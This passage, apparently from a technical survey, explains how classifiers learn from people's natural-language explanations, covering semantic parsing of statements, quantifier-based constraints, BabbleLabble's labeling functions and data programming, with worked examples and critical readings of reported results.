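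Goldwasser and Roth also trained the parser with one rule left out at a time, then had it read instructions for that rule without any labeled moves. Accuracy on the freecell rule stayed at 0.948. One of the largest drops was from 0.724 to 0.678, on a rule that needed a predicate no other rule used. In a separate test on questions about US geography, a parser that learned from 250 correct answers got 81.6% of new questions right. A comparable parser that learned from 250 logical forms got 80.4%, so on these questions checking answers was as useful as having an expert annotate every sentence.

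### Statements as features with an unknown reading

Goldwasser and Roth's all-or-nothing test requires a sentence that states the whole rule. They noted that their method suits concepts with a short definition and would be a poor way to define an object detector for photographs. Descriptions of email are somewhere in between. One person teaching a program about reminders wrote, "Some reminders will have a date and time in the subject." Other reminders don't, so even the correct reading would fail the test.

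In their 2017 paper, Srivastava and colleagues turned each statement sⱼ into a feature zⱼ of every email, equal to 1 if the statement is true of the email and 0 if it is false. A simple classifier then learns from a few labeled emails how much each feature should count, and in which direction. Hancock and colleagues' labeling functions instead each propose a label directly.

The program doesn't know the value of zⱼ because it doesn't know the right reading of sⱼ. It has only the parser's probabilities, and it adds up those of all the readings that are true of email x:

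p(zⱼ = 1 | x, sⱼ) = sum of p(l | sⱼ) over all readings l that are true of x

The goal of training is to make the known label y probable, given the email x and the set of statements S. This means adding up the possibilities for all the unknown features, which is hard to do directly. Srivastava and colleagues instead maximised a quantity that can never exceed it. For any probability distribution q over the features,

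log p(y | x, S) ≥ Σ q(z) · [log p(y | z, x) + log p(z | x, S)] + H(q)

The sum runs over all combinations z of feature values, and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out q is. The first term in the brackets depends only on the classifier and the second only on the parser. The two sides are equal when q gives each combination its exact probability given the label.

Training alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. In the first step the program keeps the classifier and parser fixed and updates q, one statement at a time:

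qⱼ(zⱼ) ∝ exp( E[log p(y | z, x)] + log p(zⱼ | x, sⱼ) )

E averages over the current estimates for the other statements. A value of zⱼ gets a high probability if it makes the known label likely and the parser's more likely readings support it. In the second step, the program keeps q fixed and adjusts the classifier and the parser separately to fit it.

A label can change the reading of a sentence such as "The subject contains the word password." Suppose the parser gives a probability of 0.5 to reading "subject" as the subject line and 0.5 to reading it as the main text, and the classifier currently gives an email a 0.9 probability of being phishing if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. One of the labeled emails is phishing and has "password" only in its subject line. The statement is true under the subject-line reading, which has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and false under the main-text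 reading, which has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The statement's probability of being true under q is therefore 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82.

In another email, labeled safe, a colleague has written "I forgot the wifi password" in the main text. Under the subject-line reading, the statement is false, with weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Under the main-text reading, it is true, with weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that the statement is false is therefore 0.40 / 0.45, or 0.89. If the parser could choose the two probabilities freely, the second step would give the subject-line reading the average of 0.82 and 0.89, or 0.85. In the next round, q for the phishing email would rise to 0.96.

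The labels can favour a reading only if it separates phishing emails from safe ones. If both readings give the same value for an email, that email provides no evidence about which is right. The method relies on people mentioning things that distinguish a concept when they explain it, so a reading that is true of every email, or of none, is probably a mistake.

This assumption can fail by chance when there are only ten labeled emails. The parser searched up to 500 candidate readings for each statement, and each concept had about 33 statements, for a total of up to about 16,500 candidates. If each candidate labeled emails by coin flip, about 16 of the 16,500 would match all ten labels. Real readings don't label emails at random, and the statements share one set of parser weights, so a grammar rule that gains weight from a chance match in one sentence will often do badly in others. But the calculation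 shows why ten labels weren't enough by themselves to identify the correct readings.

### Results on seven kinds of email

Srivastava and colleagues created the data with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In response to seven prompts, such as a request from a boss to an employee, an announcement of a new office policy or a reminder to oneself, 146 workers wrote 1,030 emails. In other tasks, workers looked through a small inbox in which half the emails were examples of a concept, then described the concept in up to five statements. A quiz screened out workers who had misunderstood the task, which left 235 statements, between 30 and 35 for each concept. The researchers had considered using real office email, but outsiders would have struggled to explain it. The invented emails are probably easier to describe, partly because the workers who wrote them and those who described them saw the same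 prompts.

The researchers trained each classifier on ten labeled emails and averaged its F1 scores over ten random selections of the training emails. About one email in seven belongs to a given concept, so a classifier that flags everything would score about 0.25. The table shows the average over all seven concepts and the results for three of them.

| Method | Average | Policy | Event | Employee request |
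|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words (bag-of-words) | 0.455 | 0.588 | 0.381 | 0.354 |
| Words and word pairs (bigrams) | 0.487 | 0.668 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Keyword filters | 0.522 | 0.748 | 0.412 | 0.429 |
| Statements, learned readings | 0.598 | 0.898 | 0.568 | 0.351 |
| Statements, perfect readings | 0.641 | 0.917 | 0.677 | 0.397 |
| Learned readings and single words | 0.649 | 0.891 | 0.604 | 0.398 |

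The paper claims a 30% relative improvement in F1 over competitive methods. That figure matches the comparison with single words (0.598 against 0.455, a 31% gain), but the gain is 23% over word pairs and only 15% over keyword filters. The researchers built the keyword filters by picking out by hand the statements that mention specific words, nearly 30% of the total, and using those words as features. This baseline therefore also benefits from what people said about the concepts, so the 15% is the better estimate of what a semantic parser adds. Asking people for keywords is enough to get the rest of the gain over single words.

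The classifiers with statements also had more help from people than those without. Hancock and colleagues found that writing one explanation took as much effort as labeling two examples. At that rate, 33 statements took as much effort as 66 labels, and a classifier with 76 labeled emails might have closed much of the gap. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the number of labels, their method stayed ahead of the single-word classifier with the same number, but they did not compare the methods at equal human effort.

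For employee requests, the statements were no better than single words. Even perfect readings scored only 0.397, less than the keyword filters, so better parsing would not have helped much. People's descriptions of this concept were not very informative. Adding single words to the learned readings raised the average from 0.598 to 0.649, slightly more than perfect parsing did, because the emails contained useful patterns that nobody had mentioned.

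The parser chose exactly the right logical form for 30% of statements, compared with 1% before training and 63% for a parser trained on annotated sentences. The classifier did surprisingly well despite so many wrong readings, partly because many of them were nearly right. Looking for "postdoc" anywhere in an email, for example, gives almost the same results as looking only in the main text. The statements also overlapped, so the classifier could do without some of them. When the researchers varied how often the parser was right, classification improved with parsing at first and then levelled off.

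These reasons also limit what the result shows about understanding. The training rewarded any reading of a statement that helped to sort the emails, whether or not the speaker meant it. The quarter of the statements that the logical language could not express counted as false for every email. Srivastava and colleagues suggested that a program should notice such a gap and ask the user what "weird addresses" are. *Learning to Ask for Conversational Machine Learning* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2019) trained a learner to choose which types of question to ask its teacher. Its reward depended on how much the teacher's answer changed the resulting classifier's performance, whereas Li and colleagues' film-question learner was rewarded for a right answer.

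### Turning "usually" into a number

The 2017 model ignored words such as "always" and "usually" because its classifier could learn from the labels how much weight to give each feature. Without labels, those words are the only guide to these weights. In 2018, Srivastava and colleagues used such words to train classifiers from descriptions and unlabeled examples alone.

Their program extracts a feature, a label, a quantifier and a type of claim from each sentence. In "Emails that I reply to are usually important", the feature is that the user replied, the label is "important" and the quantifier is "usually". The claim is about the share of answered emails that are important, P(important | replied). "I usually reply to important emails" has the same feature, label and quantifier, but its claim is about the share of important emails that the user answers, P(replied | important). A third type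 covers sentences such as "I rarely get important emails", which give the overall share of emails that are important.

A small classifier identified the type from grammatical clues, for instance whether the feature comes before the label and whether the sentence contains "if" or "that". The researchers trained it on 80 sentences about animals and used it unchanged for all their experiments. To find the quantifier, the program simply looked for the first matching word and replaced it with a fixed probability:

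| Quantifier | Probability |
|---|---|
| always, all, certainly | 0.95 |
| usually, generally, likely | 0.70 |
| most | 0.60 |
| often, half | 0.50 |
| many | 0.40 |
| sometimes, some | 0.30 |
| few, occasionally | 0.20 |
| rarely, seldom | 0.10 |
| never | 0.05 |

The sentence is now the claim P(important | replied) = 0.70. Nobody knows which emails are important, but the classifier gives each one a probability, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of important emails. The claim therefore becomes a constraint on expected labels:

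expected number of important emails among those answered − 0.70 × number answered = 0

Suppose the user has answered 20 of the 100 unlabeled emails in the inbox. Under the constraint, about 14 of the 20 should be important. If other sentences have led the classifier to give ten of the answered emails a 0.6 probability of being important and the other ten a probability of 0.2, the expected number of important emails is 6 + 2 = 8, which is 6 too few.

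The program corrects this by finding the probabilities q that satisfy the constraint and differ as little as possible from the classifier's own. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and minimising it under the constraint multiplies the odds of every answered email by the same factor, here 4.5. The emails at 0.6 have odds of 1.5, which become 6.75, a probability of 0.87. Those at 0.2 have odds of 0.25, which become 1.125, a probability of 0.53. The new expected number is 8.7 + 5.3 = 14. The emails that had higher probabilities before the correction still do, so it preserves the ranking the program learned from the other sentences.

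Teachers can contradict one another, however, and then no set of probabilities satisfies every constraint. Srivastava and colleagues therefore allowed the program to miss a constraint at a cost. They adapted a method called posterior regularization, which maximises

J(θ, q) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ) − λ · ‖E_q[φ] − b‖²

L(θ) measures how well a classifier with weights θ fits the data, and p_θ is its predictions. The last term is the squared difference between b, the value the constraints require, and E_q[φ], the value q gives. The researchers set λ, the strength of this penalty, to 0.1. If the program measures the mismatch as a number of emails, the first round multiplies the odds in the example by about 1.9 instead of 4.5, and the expected number rises from 8 to 10.7. The program then retrains the classifier, an ordinary logistic regression, using the probabilities q as labels. The next round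 starts from the new predictions and can move closer to 14. Training runs for 20 rounds.

A sentence of another type adds information about the rest of the inbox. Suppose the user also says, "I often reply to important emails." This means that the user answers half of the important emails. If 14 answered emails are important, there should be 28 important emails in total, so 14 of the 80 unanswered ones are important, or 17.5%. A program that confused the two types would conclude that only 10 of the 20 answered emails are important, which contradicts the first sentence and gives no information about the other 80.

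### Shapes, birds and email without labels

The largest set of tests used 50 artificial concepts. In each, a random process decided which colours, sizes and borders were more common among "selected" shapes than among the others. Because the researchers knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the best accuracy any classifier could reach, which averaged 0.831. Mechanical Turk workers studied labelled shapes and wrote about four sentences per concept to help someone else sort them, such as "Selected shapes occasionally have a yellow fill." The table gives the average accuracy on new shapes.

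| Method | Learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human teacher | labeled shapes | 0.802 |
| Full method | descriptions | 0.751 |
| Logistic regression | 8 labeled shapes | 0.737 |
| Human learner | descriptions | 0.734 |
| Probabilities rounded to 0 or 1 | descriptions | 0.679 |
| Feature labeling, same probabilities | descriptions | 0.659 |
| One probability for all quantifiers | descriptions | 0.545 |
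| Random guessing | nothing | 0.524 |

The method beat logistic regression by only 1.4 points, though Srivastava and colleagues described it as substantially better. Four sentences helped about as much as eight labels, or two labels per sentence, and Hancock and colleagues measured the same two-to-one ratio in collection time. If those timings carry over, teaching with sentences saved no time over labeling on this task.

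The comparison with feature labeling, an older method, is more favourable. Feature labeling was given the same features, labels and probabilities but could only use constraints of the form P(label | feature). Much of the gap between 0.659 and 0.751 therefore probably comes from sentences like "Selected shapes occasionally have a yellow fill", which describe how often selected shapes are yellow, or P(feature | label).

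When the researchers gave every quantifier the same probability, accuracy fell almost to chance, and they concluded that the learning depends on the differing strengths of quantifiers. But this test also removes direction. The shared probability is the table's average, about 0.4, so "always" and "never" mean the same thing and the program can't tell whether a feature counts for or against a concept. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 keeps the direction but discards the strength, and it gave an accuracy of 0.679. Knowing the direction therefore added about 13 points of accuracy, and knowing the strength added another 7.

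The researchers also asked new workers to sort the shapes using only the written descriptions. These workers scored 0.734, slightly but significantly lower than the program. The program had the advantage of seeing 100 unlabeled shapes during training, and the researchers suggested that fatigue might have affected the workers. They also thought that a program might be better than people at combining several probabilistic statements, and said that the result needed testing in more domains. The workers who had written the descriptions scored 0.802 on the same quiz, so some of what they knew was lost in writing or reading the descriptions. When the program did badly on a concept, the usual causes were parsing errors, such as a missed "not", or incorrect descriptions.

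The bird experiment used ten species from a collection of photographs, with 60 examples of each. Workers wrote about six statements per species, for example "A specimen that has a striped crown is likely to be a selected bird." The method consistently beat feature labeling and performed about as well as logistic regression trained on ten labeled birds. But the program did not have to recognise a striped crown in a photograph, because the collection already lists each bird's visible attributes. The workers could also consult a table of 53 attributes available to the program. The researchers had therefore solved most of the grounding problem in advance, and they had steered the workers away from words like "weird".

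For email, the researchers reused the statements from 2017. Only about a third contained a quantifier, and the program ignored the rest, including statements like "Emails from my boss are important". Some categories had so few usable statements that the researchers added ten labeled emails to the training data. The experiment therefore tests whether quantifiers help in addition to labels, not whether a program can learn without labels. The new method beat both feature labeling and the 2017 method in six of the seven categories.

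Even the experiments without labeled examples relied on some annotation. The part of the parser that finds features and labels needs the usual list of trigger words and, for more complex descriptions, sentences annotated with logical forms. In 2017 the labeled emails had helped to train the parser, but here the parser has to work well before the teaching starts.

### The meaning of "often"

Srivastava and colleagues chose the probabilities by intuition and call them "purely subjective" on their conference poster. The poster's table differs slightly from the paper's, with "many" at 0.30 instead of 0.40 and "rarely" at 0.05 instead of 0.10.

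They then checked the values against the shapes data, where they could count how often each claim was true. The frequencies for "rarely" and "often" roughly matched their guesses. "Likely" meant a much higher probability than 0.70, and "sometimes" covered too wide a range for any single number to represent. They kept their original values because tuning them on the test data would have inflated the results, and a new task would have no labels to tune them on. Small changes in the values made little difference to accuracy.

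That stability may not extend to concepts much rarer than the "selected" shapes. The paper's example is cancer. A doctor might say that a symptom is "often" a sign of cancer if 10% of patients with the symptom have cancer, compared with 1% of all patients. A program that read "often" as 0.50 would expect five times as many cases among the patients with the symptom as there really are. The penalty in posterior regularization would not correct this, because without labels the program can check the doctor's sentence only against other sentences.

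The order of quantifiers is less open to dispute than their exact values, and relying on it avoids choosing those values. *LaSQuE* (Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava, 2022) trained classifiers to take into account that "always" is stronger than "likely", and to combine several explanations by learning how much attention to give each one. It also ordered the training tasks in a curriculum. Together, the three changes raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points over earlier methods on real-world classification tasks not seen in training.

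## Explanations turned into labeling functions

A classifier that uses statements as features, like the one Srivastava and colleagues built for email, still needs labeled examples to learn how much weight to give each statement. In 2018, Hancock and colleagues used explanations to produce the labels. Their system, BabbleLabble, turns each explanation into a labeling function, a small rule that labels an example or abstains. Thirty such rules can label thousands of examples that nobody has read, and an ordinary classifier then trains on those labels.

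They tested the system on three tasks. In each, the program receives a sentence with two marked names and decides whether the sentence states a certain relation between them. In the Spouse task, the relation is marriage between people in news articles. In the Disease task, it is a chemical causing a disease, in sentences from biomedical abstracts. In the Protein task, it is a kinase, a type of enzyme, acting on a protein.

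### From a sentence to a rule

One of the Spouse sentences is about Joan Ridsdale, a payroll administrator who received a €16,000 tax bill when "her husband Gordon died". The annotator marked her and Gordon as a couple and explained, "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." Person 2 is Gordon, the second name in the sentence.

BabbleLabble's parser has about 200 rule templates and needs no training. The rules work upwards from the smallest pieces, as in the password example. In simplified notation, the result is

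`1 if "her husband" in within(person2, 3 words) else 0`

where 1 means married, −1 would mean not married, and 0 means that the function abstains. The parser may also skip words that no rule covers, so a typo need not spoil the whole explanation.

Srivastava and colleagues trained their parser to prefer some readings over others. This parser makes no choice and returns every reading it can build. Suppose it returns five for the sentence about Gordon:

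| Reading | On its own example | On the unlabeled sentences | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her husband" within three words of person 2 | married | labels a few | stays |
| "her husband" within three words of person 1 | abstains | | semantic filter drops it |
| the sentence contains a person 2 | married | labels all of them | dropped as constant |
| distance from "her husband" to person 2 is at most three words | married | same labels as the first reading | dropped as a duplicate |
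| "her husband" anywhere before person 2 | married | labels more than the first reading | dropped as less specific |

The *semantic filter* discards any reading that does not give the annotator's label to the annotator's own example. This is a weaker check than the ten labeled moves that Goldwasser and Roth used for each solitaire rule, and a bad reading can easily pass it. The *pragmatic filters* therefore compare the remaining readings on unlabeled data. They drop readings that label everything the same way or duplicate another reading, then keep only the reading with the lowest coverage for each explanation. This last step can replace a correct reading with a misreading that labels fewer sentences, such as one limited to the three words before Gordon's name.

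The table shows how the filters handled 30 explanations per task. A reading counts as correct if it matches one the researchers wrote by hand.

| | Spouse | Disease | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the parser | 156 | 102 | 122 |
| Share correct before filtering | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Dropped by the semantic filter | 19 | 34 | 44 |
| Dropped by the pragmatic filters | 118 | 40 | 58 |
| Readings left | 19 | 28 | 20 |
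| Share correct after filtering | 84% | 89% | 85% |

The percentages imply that the filters reduced about 324 wrong readings to about nine. Fewer than a third of the discards depended on the annotators' labels, and the rest required only unlabeled sentences.

The filters cannot supply a correct reading that the parser never produced. Only about 16 of the 30 Spouse explanations and 17 of the 30 Protein explanations became correct functions. Explanations usually failed because of unfamiliar wording. The parser could parse "X comes before Y" but not "the order of appearance is X, Y". Only 4% of the failures involved a concept outside the grammar, such as the subject of a sentence, and 2% were annotators' mistakes. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) addressed the wording problem by replacing the grammar with a text-to-text transformer, a neural network that rewrites one piece of text as another.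 *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) examined whether a language model could write the functions.

About 25 of the 30 Disease explanations became correct functions, probably because they began as rules a computer could already test. The task requires medical knowledge, so the researchers took Python labeling functions from an earlier project and had someone unfamiliar with BabbleLabble translate them into English. Before the experiments, the researchers also adapted the grammar to the Spouse task by collecting 500 explanations from Mechanical Turk workers and adding the most common expressions. They showed all annotators examples of the supported expressions. The Protein explanations came from experts with little programming experience at a company that studies Parkinson's disease, and they are the best test of whether the grammar carries over to a new subject.

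### Weighing votes without knowing the answers

Several functions may label the same sentence and disagree. A majority vote is the simplest solution, but it counts a reliable rule and a poor one equally. BabbleLabble instead uses data programming, which Ratner, De Sa and colleagues introduced in *Data Programming* (2016). This method estimates each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and conflict, without any correct labels.

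Suppose three functions each label the same 1,000 sentences as married or not married. Function A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%, but nobody knows these figures. A program can still count how often the functions agree:

- A and B agree on 660 sentences;
- A and C agree on 580;
- B and C agree on 540.

Write each vote v as +1 or −1, and the unknown true label Y in the same way. The product v·Y is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is a = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. Since Y² is always 1, the product of two functions' votes equals (v_A·Y)(v_B·Y). If the two functions make their mistakes independently, the average of that product is a_A × a_B. A program can measure this average without knowing Y. A and B agree 660 times and disagree 340 times, so it is (660 − 340)/1,000 = 0.32. The other two pairs give 0.16 and 0.08.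 There are now three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for A is

a_A = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8

This corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C.

Fu, Chen and colleagues later published this shortcut in *Fast and Three-rious* (2020). The 2016 method and BabbleLabble instead search for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable, summing over both possible labels of each sentence. Both approaches use the same evidence, which is ambiguous because functions with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would agree exactly as often as A, B and C do. Both therefore have to assume that the functions are, on average, better than guessing. Forward prediction in Weston's experiments had a similar ambiguity, since it could fit yes/no replies with a reversed solution.

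Once it has the accuracies, the program weights each vote by ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C. It adds up the weights for "married", subtracts those for "not married", and converts the total into a probability. If the two labels are equally common, the results are:

| A | B | C | Majority vote | Probability of "married" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| married | married | married | married | 0.97 |
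| married | married | not | married | 0.93 |
| married | not | not | not married | 0.72 |
| abstains | married | not | tie | 0.61 |

The weighted vote differs from the majority vote in the third row, because B and C together carry less weight than A. If all three functions vote on every sentence, B and C both contradict A on 15% of sentences, and A is right on 72% of those. The majority vote is then right on 83.4% of all sentences and the weighted vote on 90%.

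BabbleLabble then trains a classifier on these probabilities. For a sentence with a 0.72 probability of "married", the training loss is 0.72 times the loss for "married" plus 0.28 times the loss for "not married", so doubtful labels have less influence. The classifier is a logistic regression that uses the words and grammatical links around the two names, so it can learn from phrases that no annotator mentioned. In the Disease task, "could produce a" between the chemical and the disease became one of its strongest signals, although none of those words appeared in the explanations.

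Weighting matters only if the functions overlap and conflict. In *Snorkel*, the paper on the software BabbleLabble uses for this step, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) compared cases by the average number of votes per example. With very few votes, the functions rarely conflict, and with very many, the majority is almost always right if the functions are better than chance on average, so they expected weighting to help most in between. A version of the Spouse task with 11 functions averaged only 1.4 votes per example. Training the classifier on weighted labels instead of an unweighted average raised its F1 score on that task by 1.4 points, from 52.8 to 54.2. The gain on the chemical and disease task was 3.3 points.

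Later evidence for weighting the votes is weaker still. *WRENCH* (2021) compared ways to combine votes on 14 data sets. A plain majority vote scored about 57 on average, and data programming about 56. On the Spouse data, data programming scored 21.1 and a newer weighting method 46.6. Hancock and colleagues didn't test a majority vote, so their results don't show how much of BabbleLabble's performance depends on estimating accuracies. Most of it may come from just applying the rules to thousands of sentences.

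### The guarantee and its conditions

The 2016 paper proves that this procedure can work as well as labeling by hand, in a certain sense. Let m be the number of functions and S the set of unlabeled examples. The simplest version of the theorem requires at least 2,000 functions, each of which votes on 30% to 50% of examples and is right 80% to 90% of the time. If

|S| ≥ (356 / ε²) · log(m / 3ε),

then the average squared error in the estimated accuracies is at most ε². The classifier's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most χ + ε/(27ρ), where χ is the error of the training procedure itself and ρ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With 2,000 functions and ε = 0.1, the formula asks for about 313,000 unlabeled examples. Halving ε raises this to about 1.35 million, a little more than four times as many.

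Halving the error of a model trained on hand labels takes about four times as many labels. Data programming scales in roughly the same way, but only the unlabeled set has to grow, and the number of labeling functions can stay fixed. This formalizes the hope that a few sentences can replace thousands of labels.

The theorem's numerical conditions are far from what is used in practice. Ratner and colleagues used between seven and 146 functions in their own experiments, and BabbleLabble used 19 to 28. The formula in Ratner and colleagues' appendix requires about 15,000 functions if they remain 80% to 90% accurate but some vote on only 5% of examples. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a method can succeed without meeting them. The theorem mainly shows how the error shrinks as data are added, and whether 20 functions are enough has to be tested by experiment.

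The true pattern of votes must also fit the assumed model exactly. In the simple version, this means the functions must make their mistakes independently. Suppose B is a copy of C, so that both are right 60% of the time. They now agree on every sentence, and each agrees with A on 58%. The calculation above then gives √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16 for A, which corresponds to an accuracy of 58%, and it puts both copies at 100% because it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The *Snorkel* paper gives a larger example, with five identical functions that are right half the time and five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence rates the first group at 100% and the second at 50%.

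BabbleLabble's filters remove exact duplicates, but two annotators who both mention "husband" will still produce rules that make many of the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues let users declare such dependencies and proved a similar theorem for that case. Declaring them added 2.3 F1 points on a task of finding disease names. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, found that modeling dependencies can also make the classifier worse. They wrote 135 rules for film reviews based on single words and word pairs, and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. Modeling more than a handful of sensible dependencies lowered the classifier's ROC-AUC, a measure of how reliably it ranks positive examples above negative ones, by up to 8 points compared with ignoring them all. They suspected that the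 rules were already close to independent, so the extra terms mostly added errors. Ordinary overlap between rules may therefore be safer to ignore, although exact duplicates are still harmful.

BabbleLabble's model is wrong even if the annotators' mistakes are independent, because it assumes that a function votes equally often whatever the true label is. The "her husband" function can only vote "married" or abstain, and it should vote much more often on married pairs. An abstention is therefore weak evidence against marriage, but the model doesn't use it. The model also has no term for how common each label is, which amounts to assuming that half the pairs are married. In the Spouse test set 8% are, and with that share the 0.72 in the third row of the table above falls to 0.18. Fu and colleagues later proved error bounds that do not require the model to match the data exactly.

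The theorem's remaining condition on the data is that, once the votes are known, the words of the sentence provide no further information about the label. If that were true and the estimated accuracies were right, no classifier that uses the words could do better than the weighted vote. Yet BabbleLabble's final classifier scored 4.3 F1 points higher, on average, than the weighted vote applied directly to the test sentences. The classifier is useful largely because this condition fails. The *Snorkel* paper gives an example from the chemical and disease task, in which none of the 33 functions voted on a sentence about muscle weakness after magnesium, but the neural network trained on their labels classified it correctly.

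### Thirty explanations against thousands of labels

Hancock and colleagues compared BabbleLabble, using 30 explanations per task, with the same kind of classifier trained on hand labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training data | Spouse | Disease | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
| 30 labels | 15.5 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |
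| 150 labels | 16.4 | 34.4 | 46.8 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 labels | 22.8 | 41.9 | 57.6 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | – |
| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | – | – |

The 30 explanations matched about 150 labels on the Protein task, about 1,000 on the Disease task and between 3,000 and 10,000 on the Spouse task. The paper therefore claims that explaining is 5 to 100 times faster than labeling. But the 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, so the speedup is only half as large, about 2.5 times for Protein and more than 50 times for Spouse. The Disease comparison is weak evidence about an annotator's time because its explanations were translated from existing rules. The figures also exclude the work of building the grammar.

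The advantage of explanations disappears as hand labels accumulate, because correct labels are better than noisy ones if there are enough of them. Hand labels overtook the explanations at 300 examples on Protein, 3,000 on Disease and 10,000 on Spouse.

Spouse differs so much from the others partly because married couples are rare. A random sample of 30 sentences contains two or three. A classifier that marks every pair as married would score about 15, and the classifier with 300 labels scored only 17.2. An annotator who writes "husband" supplies a pattern that the classifier would otherwise have to infer from a few dozen positive examples. On Disease, where 23% of pairs are positive, marking every pair as positive scores about 37. That is more than the classifier achieved with 150 labels and only five points less than BabbleLabble.

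In the *Snorkel* paper, Ratner and colleagues had compared rule writing with hand labeling, using people who could program. Fourteen biomedical researchers took a day's course and wrote Python labeling functions for the Spouse task. Their models averaged an F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of hand labels, about 2,500 each. In Hancock and colleagues' experiments, a simpler classifier scored 41.8 on the same task with 3,000 labels. The choice of classifier can therefore affect the score from hand labels as much as switching from labels to rules does.

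The labeled development sets are a more serious difficulty. To choose settings such as the learning rate, the researchers used 2,796 labeled examples for Spouse, 773 for Disease and 1,011 for Protein. Both methods used these labels, but someone with only 30 explanations would not have them. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to weak supervision in general, meaning training on cheap, noisy labels. On eight data sets, they found that weak supervision methods outperformed the noisy labels they were trained on only when correct labels were available for choosing settings. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model directly on those correct labels usually worked better, often with as few as ten per category.

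The table above allows a rough version of this test for BabbleLabble. Training on as many labels as the development set contains would have given scores of about 41 on Spouse and Disease and nearly 58 on Protein. Training with explanations scored clearly higher on Spouse, about the same on Disease and ten points lower on Protein.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the data sets Zhu and colleagues used were too easy. They measured how many correct labels ordinary training needs to match weak supervision, including weak supervision followed by further training on the same labels. Ordinary training needed fewer than 200 on four of six older data sets, but more than 1,000 on two harder ones (bank customers' questions in 77 categories and product reviews in 31). On contract clauses, where over 90% of sentences belong to one category, it did not catch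 up even with all the available labels.

These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. A thousand labels over 77 categories is about 13 per category, close to the number at which Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary training starts to do better. Both studies, like the Spouse results, suggest that written rules are most useful when a random sample contains very few examples of a category.

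### When a misreading matters

Hancock and colleagues also varied the quality of the parser, removing the filters in one test and replacing the parser's output with correct, hand-written readings in another. They then used the same readings as features of a classifier, as Srivastava and colleagues had done, and again compared the ordinary parser with a perfect one. The first row, which is not from the paper, gives the approximate score for marking every pair as positive.

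| Method | Spouse | Disease | Protein | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything positive | 15 | 37 | 36 | 29 |
| Functions, no filters | 15.7 | 39.8 | 38.2 | 31.2 |
| Functions, with filters | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Functions, perfect parser | 49.8 | 43.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| Features, ordinary parser | 33.9 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 37.1 |
| Features, perfect parser | 39.2 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 42.3 |

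Without the filters, the system did little better than labeling every example positive. After the filters removed the worst misreadings, the rest had little effect, and a perfect parser added only 0.2 points.

The perfect parser should also have recovered the explanations that the ordinary one lost, which in two tasks were nearly half of the total. This made no difference, which suggests that the explanations repeated one another. If several annotators mention "wife" or "husband", the classifier can learn the pattern from whichever explanations the parser could interpret.

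Some misreadings made better rules than the correct readings did. One Spouse annotator gave as a reason that "husband" came right before person 1. This was true of the example, but the function that checked for it was right on only 13.6% of the sentences it labeled. A misreading that checked for "husband" before person 2 was right on 66.2%. A sentence that introduces someone's husband usually names the other spouse first, as with Joan Ridsdale and Gordon.

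The researchers looked for other such cases by changing one predicate at a time in the correct readings. For 57% of the readings, they found a changed version that was more accurate. They could try many changes to each reading and keep the best, so 57% isn't the chance that a random misreading is an improvement. They also measured accuracy on the test set, so some of the improvements were probably luck. Still, the search shows that an annotator's exact words are rarely the best possible rule. The accuracy of the misreadings that passed the filters was, on average, less than 2.5 percentage points below that of the correct readings.

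An error in a labeling function reaches the classifier only through the training labels. If a misread rule labels 500 sentences and gets 100 wrong, those 100 will usually contain many different phrases, while the correct ones share words such as "married" and "wedding". The classifier sees thousands of sentences and can learn the shared words despite the errors. Adding unlabeled sentences improves the result even if the number of functions stays the same.

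When explanations serve as features, the classifier sees only the answers to those tests and learns their weights from labeled examples alone. A misread test remains a bad input for every sentence, and an explanation that the parser couldn't read provides no input. The classifier has no extra sentences from which to recover the pattern. Perfect parsing therefore added 5.2 points on average, similar to the 4.3 points that Srivastava and colleagues gained from perfect readings of their email statements.

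The comparison tests only part of the 2017 method, which also trained its parser on the labels. With a perfect parser, features scored slightly higher than functions on Disease (43.8 against 43.2), so the functions' average advantage comes from the other two tasks.

A classifier can tolerate misread explanations only if the errors are scattered. If a grammar confused "person 1" with "person 2" in every explanation, the wrong labels would all err in the same way, and more unlabeled data would only reinforce the mistake. The semantic filter would catch many of these errors by checking parses against labeled examples, but the shape and bird descriptions had no such examples.

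## Making explanation-based rules cover more text

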